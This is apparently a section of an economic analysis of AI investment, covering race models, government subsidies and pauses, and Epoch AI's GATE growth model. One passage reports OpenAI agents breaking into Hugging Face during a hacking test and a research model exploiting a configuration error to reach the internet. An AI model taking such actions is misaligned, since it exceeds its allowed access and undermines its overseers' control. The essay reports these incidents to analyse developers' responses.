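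This protection could disappear. Some US companies have already moved work to Chinese models to save money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They say R1 was never useful for those tasks. The calm after R1 is therefore weak evidence about how the newer models will affect closed developers' returns.

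Competition between closed developers can also discourage investment. Gui and Dai extend their model to two developers and find that revenue may rise more slowly with capability when both are scaling up. Each developer then gains less from a larger model and becomes more sensitive to energy costs. In the contest model, by contrast, a firm spends only because it has a rival. A forecaster has to decide how much of a firm's return comes from overtaking rivals and how much from serving a market it shares with them.

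### Too much of one kind of research, too little of another

Suppose a new AI product is worth $12 billion a year to society and the first firm to finish it wins $10 billion. If two firms are a month apart, the slower one would pay almost $10 billion to arrive first. Society would gain only one extra month of the product, worth $1 billion. Most of the firm's reward would come from taking the prize from its rival.

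The same firms may refuse to fund research that all of them need. Suppose a study of training methods would cost $100 million and save each of five developers $50 million. Together they would save $250 million, but if the results leaked, a firm that paid for the study alone would lose $50 million. Economists call the benefits to the other firms spillovers. Firms in the same market, or even a single firm, can therefore spend too much on near-identical products and too little on basic research.

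In comments released by Epoch AI, a reviewer of *GATE* suggests that winner-take-all markets may act like a subsidy for research, because firms overinvest to strengthen their claim to future monopoly profits. The reviewer adds that firms ignore both the knowledge that benefits others and the harm AI may do, so it isn't obvious whether they do too much research or too little.

Rivals may also duplicate each other's research, which the exponent λ in the research equation is meant to account for. Shared tests could increase this duplication. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who divide their investment among skills such as maths, coding and science, and who care about their ranking in each. It measures how far they end up investing in the same skills. Some duplication is useful, though, because several independent attempts are more likely to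 succeed than one.

### Models of AI companies in a race

The most direct application to AI investment is *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements. Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions. Investment by the whole industry improves the technology, but most of the reward goes to the winners. Firms can also borrow and hold stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals, and found that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, presumably because extra capacity then creates less new business and firms mostly compete for existing business.

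If the four large companies' 2026 plans involved overinvestment of 1.5 times, about $240 billion of the $730 billion would be excessive. The estimate assumes a winner-take-most market, which looks less likely as open models become cheaper and better. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as saying that demand for AI "could justify a substantial expansion in computational power". But he worries that more capacity needs higher productivity to pay for it, so a larger boom is more likely to disappoint.

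Other recent models concern the speed of research more than the size of budgets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers who choose what share of their computing power to use for improving AI. They race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy every developer's stake. In the model, racing developers take 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research.

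Those figures are less informative than they look. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of the contest until developers chose to put half their computing power into research. In the model, chip stocks double every six months whatever the developers do, and the developers' payoff excludes sales to customers. Because growing chip stocks offset a smaller research share, halving the share adds only about four months. By Gan's formula, a timeline of 69 months would require cutting research to about 0.06% of computing power, nearly stopping it.

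Gan also finds that each developer is more eager to race when there are more developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and reach a similar result. With more firms, the industry's total resources stay the same but a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, because a disaster would affect them whether or not they took part. The same logic applies to the contest in which staying out costs $40 billion.

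### Are the companies trapped?

A firm is trapped when it would accept a smaller budget if its rivals did the same, but would be worse off cutting alone. Every firm in the Tullock contest is trapped in this way. If they all halved their spending, each would have the same chance of winning as before and would save money.

Some executives have described rivals having a similar effect on the pace of AI development. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). By September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Amodei was publicly advocating slower development.

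Fudenberg and Koh's model helps to interpret these statements. Two firms develop AI until they choose to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits grows as the technology advances. A firm wants to continue while further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. If the risk is low, it continues whatever its rival does, and the firms wouldn't keep a promise to pause together. If the risk is high, it wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Hassabis and Amodei described the second situation. However, an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that he doesn't expect to happen. Both men were also talking about safety, and neither said that his company was spending more than AI was worth.

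Companies in a close race should have similar budgets, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 2022, Amazon's capital expenditure was 2.7 times that of Microsoft, which spent the least of the four companies. Amazon's and Meta's plans for 2026 differ by a factor of only about 1.6. The narrower gap is consistent with a close race, although Amazon's spending on warehouses exaggerates the 2022 gap.

Sequoia Capital describes an arms race in which the cloud companies respond to one another's escalation. The simple contest model doesn't predict this. With four equal firms, if a firm's rivals together spend another $3 billion, it does best to spend about $1 billion less, because its own dollars now improve its odds by less. Budgets may instead rise together because all four companies have seen the same growth in demand, or because each treats its rivals' orders as information about future demand.

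Differences between AI developers are harder to reconcile with a spending trap. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, while Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. If revenue were proportional to spending, OpenAI would earn more than 60% of their combined revenue even if Anthropic's spending reached $30 billion for the year. OpenAI's actual share in the third quarter was about 37%. The companies count revenue differently, and today's spending also pays for future models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how well a developer uses its chips matters at least as much as how many it buys.

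Anthropic also held back from buying enough capacity for another tenfold rise in revenue. Moonshot and Z.ai stay in the market with far smaller budgets. Competition clearly affects what these companies spend, but it hasn't forced them all to spend similar amounts. A model that assumes every developer must match the largest budget would overstate investment.

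## What governments would fund, subsidise or stop

A government can gain from an AI system that loses money for the company that built it, because it also taxes the extra output of businesses that use the system. US federal taxes take about 17% of GDP. At that average rate, AI that added $1 trillion a year to the American economy would bring in roughly $170 billion in annual federal revenue, even if competition had eliminated developers' profits.

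The average tax rate probably overstates what the government would collect from growth driven by AI. Personal income and payroll taxes raise more than 80% of US federal revenue, mostly from wages, while companies pay 21% on their profits. If AI moved income from workers to companies, tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy just as more people needed unemployment support. A developer doesn't bear that shortfall, or the higher power bills and water shortages that its data centres may cause nearby, but voters can remove a government that ignores these problems.

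Governments also care about power relative to other countries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. It also claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. If that is true, a larger training run may raise both countries' capabilities without widening the gap. A government that mainly wants a lead could then prefer to spend its next billion on security, which a company treats as overhead.

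### Two states that value their lead

A small invented model shows how these aims interact. Two similar states spend x and y billion dollars a year on AI. The first state's net benefit is

a ln x + s ln(x/y) − x − d(x + y)

The first term is the value of the state's own level of AI, which covers tax revenue and useful services. The logarithm makes every doubling of spending worth the same amount. The second term is the value of the state's lead over the other state, which is zero when they spend equally. The last term is the harm that AI does to the state's public, which is d dollars for each dollar that either state spends.

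If the state takes its rival's budget as given, it spends until another dollar brings no net benefit, so (a + s)/x = 1 + d and

x = (a + s)/(1 + d)

If the two states agree to spend the same amount, the lead disappears from the calculation and each counts the harm from both budgets. The best common budget is then

x = a/(1 + 2d)

| What the states recognise | a | s | d | Each acting alone, $ billion | By agreement, $ billion |
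|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Economic value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Military value as well | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Harm as well | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 33 |

Recognition raises spending in the second and third rows, as it does in Davidson's model. In the third row, each state spends half its budget pursuing a lead that neither gets. Recognising harm then halves spending, but leaves it at ten times the original $10 billion. With these values, a state acting alone would return to $10 billion only if d reached 19, whereas two states with an agreement would return to it if d reached 4.5.

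Whether an agreement lasts depends on what a state gains by breaking it. In the third row, suppose that one state secretly raises its budget from $100 billion to $200 billion, and that its rival notices after a year and abandons the agreement for good. The cheat gains about $139 billion from its higher level and its lead, at a cost of $100 billion, so it comes out $39 billion ahead. In every later year it is $31 billion worse off than if both had kept their word. Let δ be the weight it puts on each year relative to the one before. Cheating pays if

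39 > 31 × δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ is below 0.56. Most governments are more patient than that, but δ also includes the chance that the contest is still open a year later. A state would cheat if it thought the chance of someone winning decisively within the year was above 44%. If inspectors could detect cheating within a month, the same 44% would apply to a single month, and far fewer governments would take the risk. Fear of shared harm helps a little too. In the last row of the table, the limit rises to 51%.

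Fudan University summarises a proposal for a joint pause that has similar conditions. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop together, with effective verification, because one that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

### How large a national project could be

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Epoch AI then estimated what such a project could achieve if the government pooled private computing resources and spent on the scale of earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget peaked at around 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion a year today.

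Epoch AI estimates the computation in two ways. The first assumes three years of spending at the Apollo level, with four fifths of the money going to hardware. If performance per dollar starts at the H100's level and improves 1.3-fold a year, a 100-day run would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure assumes that chips work at 40% of their top speed, and it includes a doubling because the run would use faster, less precise arithmetic.

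The second method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to US companies and gives a stock equal to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch AI says these could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, the figure given earlier for a national project. Its headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, or 400 times Grok 4. The 3 × 10²⁹ figure looks somewhat high, because at 3 × 10²² FLOP a year for each H100, and with the first method's allowances for speed and precision, 27 million chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ in 100 days.

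Epoch AI calculates that the project's chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies were planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Building enough gas-fired capacity for the project would cost about $8 billion, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Epoch AI therefore expects chips to run short before power does.

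Epoch AI's power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. Its stated assumptions seem to give that figure only if a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws just 40% of its maximum power. Real chips draw considerably more than that while they wait for data. If the chips drew their maximum power, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity, and the government would have to take power from existing users.

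Private budgets have since overtaken this estimate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend three times the Apollo figure in 2026. A government would now contribute more by pooling rival companies' chips for a single training run than by adding money. Epoch AI estimates that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computation.

A project would also face obstacles that money can't easily remove. Developers usually learn to manage a much larger run by trying intermediate sizes first, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A threat of war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start the project, but could also cut off the supply of advanced chips. And a project that began in 2027 would depend almost entirely on chips that companies had already bought, so the government would need their cooperation or the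 legal power to take over their data centres.

### What governments have paid for

No government has announced AI spending on that scale. The closest American effort in name is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project, but only Congress can provide the money. The table lists some of the larger public commitments to AI and chips.

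| Commitment | Type | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Grants and loans for chip factories | $39 billion |
| The same law | Tax credit for chip factories | 25% of the investment, 35% from 2026 |
| Third phase of China's national chip fund, 2024 | State investment in chip companies | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion |
| EU's InvestAI, 2025 | Public money for AI, including large data centres | €50 billion |
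| Texas sales tax exemption | Tax break for data centres | over $1 billion a year |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, 2025 | Procurement | up to $0.8 billion |

Most of these sums cover several years, and they are small compared with private spending. The Chinese fund's entire capital is less than the four American companies spend in a month. The European Commission advertises €200 billion, but it hopes to raise €150 billion of that from private investors. The Pentagon's contracts could pay all four developers together less than a twentieth of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Those contracts matter mostly because they suggest that the armed forces might buy much more later.

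The Texas figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. At the state's 6.25% sales tax rate, a $1 billion tax break corresponds to about $16 billion of purchases. In the one-firm model with b = 0.5, removing a 6.25% tax on all computation would make the best training run 13% larger. The real effect on total investment is probably smaller, because many states offer similar exemptions and a company that lost the Texas one could build elsewhere. The subsidy may therefore determine where a data centre is built more often than whether it is built at all.

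Governments can also reduce investment through export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. For a Chinese developer, this works like a higher price for computation, which in the one-firm model reduces both its spending and the size of its training runs. But a state that cares about its technological lead may compensate by paying for domestic chip factories, so a control that reduces private investment can increase public investment. Controls also reduce American chip makers' sales. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, which meant giving up some of the technological lead for revenue.

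In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the "IV. The Project" section of *Situational Awareness* that officials in Washington would become frightened "somewhere around 26/27" and start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He was about right on when AI would alarm people, but the response in 2026 was mostly to try to slow AI down or make it safer.

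### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI writes that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each type of work separately, and for two weeks it also suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs, evaluations and work on products continued. OpenAI let the largest run go ahead on 28 August.

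A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI stopped all training and internal use of its most capable models. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Training now takes place without internet access, and agents practise on stored copies of web pages instead (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*). By early December, OpenAI had released another leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

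The pauses themselves slowed OpenAI's progress only a little. At the recent growth rates of effective compute, stopping everything for 11 days would lose 0.03 to 0.045 orders of magnitude. The new safeguards may slow progress more. Fortune reports that they add an average of 20% to the computation needed for parts of training. If that applied to all of training, the loss would be 0.08 orders of magnitude, or 19 to 29 days of growth. The extra computation would also raise the price of a training run. In the one-firm model with b = 0.5, a 20% higher price makes the best run 31% smaller and reduces spending on it by 17%.

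Anthropic's delay is longer, and it didn't follow an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that smaller research runs continue. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security still wasn't good enough in January.

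If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose 0.12 to 0.17 orders of magnitude of effective compute. A pause in pretraining alone should lose less, because research continues and the later run can use better algorithms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is therefore an eighth to a quarter of the American lead, and possibly half of Anthropic's lead over a domestic rival, if it has one.

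The delay barely changes what Anthropic spends, because the company still owes about $8 billion for computing capacity every six weeks. It can use the chips for customers or other research in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses also didn't lead the four big technology companies to cut their investment plans. So far, fear of what AI might do has changed when developers train their models and how many people work on safety, but it has barely affected capital spending.

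Davidson's one-way switch leaves out even these short delays, though a forecaster could easily add them by shifting the spending curve a few weeks later. But during a long pause, investors might stop paying for data centres that developers weren't allowed to use, and suppliers might cancel expansions that would take years to restart.

### The data-centre pause in Texas

Governments can act on investment more directly by refusing permission to build or connect a data centre. Texas is the fastest-growing US market for data centres. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' finances, power and water use, and stopped new ones from joining the state's grid until the audit was finished. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data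 centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

Texas had two pauses, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains. In August, the grid operator ERCOT postponed its study of how much power the first group of projects could have, and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also suspended their environmental permits. State officials were issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections.

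Neither pause covered everything. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the grid order exempted projects with their own power supply and those outside ERCOT's territory, such as in El Paso. Developers could therefore keep building if they installed gas generators on site. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX received a permit for a $24 billion data centre after permitting resumed.

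The 474 gigawatts is a poor measure of the investment at stake. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the study. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or 2% to 3% of Amodei's figure for the yearly cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity. The lost time will probably matter more. If a data centre earns 30% of its value each year, as in the earlier example about waiting, a four-month delay costs a tenth of that value.

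Regulators got the information they wanted by threatening to withhold connections. Only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had answered an earlier survey, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the governor's audit responded. By 3 December, however, only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers.

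The next restrictions may last longer. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). She takes office in January. Texas lawmakers have proposed ending the tax breaks, and the state's utility regulators are considering a standard contract that would make data centres pay the full cost of their grid connections. New York began its own year-long halt in July.

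Even a nationwide ban on new power connections wouldn't stop computing capacity from growing. Epoch AI assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. If companies could replace all their old chips at that pace, the same power supply would support 1.4 times as much computation a year later. Capacity has recently grown much faster than that. Companies would probably respond to a ban by building more data centres abroad.

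### The White House accord and proposed laws

The federal government has been much more cautious than Texas about stopping anything. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The accord does not limit spending or the size of a training run. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it also has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

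After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the promises in the accord. The companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, is considering compulsory incident reporting. He told an interviewer that he wanted the government to stay informed without "holding people back", as MeriTalk reports in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Auditors cost very little compared with chips, so the accord should hardly affect investment unless an audit leads a company to delay a model.

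Some of the strongest calls for restraint have come from the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, and of being naive about China. The statement did not itself stop any development. Amodei's November essay went further, proposing a law that would let regulators block both the training and the release of a model. It also called for independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In the two-state model, such evaluators would help an agreement last because a rival would notice cheating sooner, provided every country involved let them in.

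Congress has begun to consider similar powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. All three were still proposals in early December, and one was only a discussion draft.

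A law of this kind could change investment before a regulator blocked anything. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance it won't be allowed to release a model, the run's expected earnings fall by 20%, and with b = 0.5 its best size falls by 36%. But if the rules slowed every developer, models would also go out of date more slowly. If models stayed in use twice as long, the best budget for each run could quadruple. Developers would then train fewer models and might spend much more on each, unless the law also limited the size of a run.

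## Solving for investment inside a growth model

Epoch AI built *GATE* to work out how much the world should invest in AI, given what people would have to give up now and how much more they could produce later. Users set assumptions about technology, such as how much computation full automation takes, and about people's preferences, such as how impatient they are. The model then solves for spending in every year, so users don't enter a spending curve or a date for recognition.

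In the model, an imaginary planner invests on behalf of one household that represents everyone. The model has no companies, prices or governments.

### One cycle of the model

World output starts at $110 trillion a year. The planner divides it five ways:

output = consumption + chips + chip research + software research + other capital

"Chips" includes the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. "Other capital" is everything else that lasts, such as ordinary factories and machinery.

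Spending on chips adds to the world's stock of computing power, Q, in FLOP a year. If H is the FLOP a year that one dollar of new hardware provides and i is the amount of hardware installed, then

yearly change in Q = i × H − 0.30 × Q

The last term is there because about 30% of the hardware fails each year.

Chip efficiency H and software efficiency S both follow the semi-endogenous research equation, θ × R^λ × A^(−φ), with an added factor that slows growth as they approach physical limits. By default, H can improve 100,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude. After a thousandfold improvement, two of the five remain, so H grows at two fifths of the rate that the equation alone would give.

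*GATE* takes its estimate of the return to chip research from Davidson but corrects for rising prices, which he ignored. Part of any increase in research budgets goes to higher pay, so the model multiplies λ by 0.35. Doubling real research effort still yields about 5.2 doublings of chip efficiency, but doubling research spending yields only 1.8. The same correction would cut Davidson's software return from 1.25 to 0.44. Research budgets would then have to grow more than twice as fast as software improves to keep it improving at a steady rate.

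Effective compute, C, is Q × S, and it changes each year by

g(S) × C − 0.30 × C + i × H × S

The first term is the gain from better software on existing chips, the second is the loss from failures, and the last is newly installed hardware.

The planner then splits effective compute between training AI and running it. All training adds to a single endless run that starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. AI that can do every task requires about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Letting an AI reason for longer can replace some training, which at the default settings makes a run count as up to about 300 times larger. The share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting level until this adjusted total reaches roughly 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After that, every tenfold increase automates about a sixth of the tasks that remained at the start.

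"Digital workers" run on the compute left over after training. Matching one person takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year at the easiest task and 10²⁴ at the hardest. One H100 could therefore replace 30 million people at the easiest task, but replacing one person at the hardest would take 33 H100s.

Digital workers and people together produce the next year's output, but the tasks that only people can do limit how much they produce. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks and the amount of other capital stays the same. At the default settings, output is twice what it would be without AI if the displaced workers stop working, and about three times if they all move to the remaining tasks. The planner can then spend more on chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

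### What the planner is trying to achieve

The planner chooses the five shares and the split of compute to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β is impatience (5% a year), n is population growth (0.25%) and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With η at its default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone twice as rich, and under 4% as much to someone ten times as rich.

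The prospect of growth partly discourages investment, since the planner has to take money from people who are still fairly poor to benefit people who will be rich, but the reward for investing outweighs this. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, argue that AI could capture much of that through full automation. Bringing full automation forward by one year could then be worth tens of trillions of dollars before discounting.

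No formula gives the best plan directly, so a computer starts with a guess for all the years and adjusts it in small steps for as long as the household's total improves. The planner has five free choices a year and the calculation normally covers 160 years, so each plan consists of 800 numbers.

### The cost of building quickly

The planner can't cheaply buy everything in the first year, because the model includes adjustment costs. For ordinary capital,

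cost = I + aI²/(2K)

where I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and a is one year by default. Suppose a country has $100 billion of machinery. Adding $10 billion costs $10.5 billion, but adding $100 billion in a single year costs $150 billion. If the country spreads the same expansion over two years, and nothing wears out, it pays $62.5 billion in the first year and $58.3 billion in the second, a total of about $121 billion. The formula therefore gives the planner a reason to build gradually without setting any limit on growth.

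According to Epoch AI's documentation, adjustment costs take around 70% of a year's investment if that investment equals the entire capital stock. The formula gives 27%, so the 70% seems to be the share that becomes capital.

Costs rise much faster for chips:

cost = K/(4a) × ((1 + aI/K)⁴ − 1)

Here *a* is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. The table shows what each extra dollar's worth of capital costs under the two formulas.

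| Capital added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10.00 |

In the model, just replacing the 30% of chips that fail each year more than doubles their price. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the formula gives a cost of about $15 for each dollar of hardware. Buyers have paid high prices, but nothing close to 15 times the normal price. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgment, reasoning that chip production must be harder to expand than ordinary capital.

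The formula also treats the whole extra cost as wasted output. In a real shortage, much of the extra money becomes profit for Nvidia and its suppliers, who can spend it on something else.

### Default results and actual spending

Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, report that its default settings give an optimal level of AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025. The table compares the model's results with capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

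| | AI investment per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Model at launch, March 2025 | nearly $20 trillion | 20% |
| Default settings, June 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
| June 2025, with the research wedge and uncertainty | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| The four companies, 2025 | $0.4 trillion | 0.4% |
| The four companies, plans for 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% |

The companies' figures leave out other investors and most research, but these omissions can't explain a gap of about 60-fold in 2025. Even if the four budgets kept growing by about 78% a year, the rate the companies plan for 2026, they would take about six more years to reach $25 trillion.

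The difference in computation is much smaller than the difference in dollars. Epoch AI's documentation puts the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which is worth only about $10 billion at the model's hardware price. If the planner spent $10 trillion on chips in the first year, then under the adjustment-cost formula it would get hardware that normally costs about $42 billion, and the rest would be the extra cost of buying so quickly. The $25 trillion is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the world should buy.

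The growth results are just as extreme. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. In the simulations, growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI that can do between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and recommend using the model for broad patterns instead of precise numbers.

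In an episode of their podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. They also tried to remove the boom by changing the model's settings. Fradkin made automation start later, closer to the compute needed for full automation, but this delayed the jump in output by only a year. Benzell entered the largest compute requirement the public version accepts, 10⁴¹ FLOP, and still got 10% growth in 2030. They object that a model of this kind should at least allow for the possibility that AI does not take off.

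More boldly, Potlogea and Ho think the results are some evidence that the world spends too little on AI, although they can't identify the main reason for the shortfall. Regulation, taxes, doubts about robots and caution among investors could all contribute. The evidence is weak because the same settings produce a growth forecast that Potlogea and Ho reject.

### A planner who has always known

The planner has perfect foresight, so it knows from the first day how much computation every task will take and that AI will eventually do them all. Spending therefore jumps immediately from $200 billion on computing hardware to trillions of dollars. In Davidson's terms, recognition happens before the simulation begins.

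The jump comes well before any new tasks can be automated. Even with the allowance for longer reasoning, the first training run would have to grow more than 200-fold to automate anything new. Real investors usually want to see revenue from one expansion before they pay for the next, whereas the planner can rely on revenue that is years away.

The model therefore can't predict when investors will recognize AI's potential. A planner who started in 2015 with that year's chips would presumably have begun spending heavily on AI in 2015. The model can estimate how much investors would want to spend once they were certain about AI and could collect every benefit from it. Epoch AI has written two optional additions that relax these assumptions a little.

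### A planner who undervalues research

Spillovers lead companies to do less research than a planner would. The first addition, a "research wedge" ξ, reproduces this by making the planner believe that a research budget of R is only as effective as R/ξ.

*GATE* describes the calculation in two steps. The planner makes a plan for the entire simulation using the false belief, and the model then runs the economy with that plan and the true research equation. Chips and software improve faster than the planner expected, but the planner never notices and never changes the plan. Epoch AI left out yearly replanning because it would take much more computing time. (Its documentation describes the wedge differently, as lowering the true returns to research too.)

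A real company would underinvest even if all its beliefs were correct, because nobody pays it for the benefit its research brings to rivals. It would also see how quickly chips were improving and adjust its orders, whereas the planner buys chips for decades based on a bad forecast.

Potlogea and Ho report that a wedge of 10 hardly changes investment in the first year. One likely reason is that the wedge applies only to research, and the planner also spends heavily on chips. Another is that a wedge of 10 is weaker than it sounds. With λ at 0.14, a tenth of the research budget still produces 10^(−0.14) ≈ 72% of the progress, so the planner undervalues the last research dollar by only 28%. For a given value of progress, that lowers the best research budget by 31%. An investor who kept only a tenth of the value would lower it by 93%. (The paper's printed formula omits a factor of 1/ξ and would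 make research look more rewarding, so these figures follow the written description.)

The small effect doesn't show that spillovers are unimportant, because the wedge doesn't apply to spending on training runs and data centres. In a market, investors who capture only part of the benefits would spend less on these too.

### A planner who can only get good news

The second addition makes the planner unsure how much AI will ever be able to do. The planner considers several possible paths of automation. They are identical at first, but all except one of them level off before AI can do everything. As AI passes each of these plateaus, the planner rules out the path that stopped there and makes a new plan.

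Epoch AI gives an example in which investors start with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will do everything. Once AI passes half of all tasks, only the last two possibilities remain. The paper's rule keeps them in the same proportion, which makes them 60% and 40%. The documentation gives 55% and 45% because it splits the 50 points from the eliminated possibility equally between them. Once AI passes 80% of tasks, investors are certain that it will do everything.

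The investors' confidence in full automation rises from 20% to 40% to 100%. It can never fall, because the true path in the model is always the most favourable one that investors considered. *GATE* explains that full automation had to happen in the model because Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to it.

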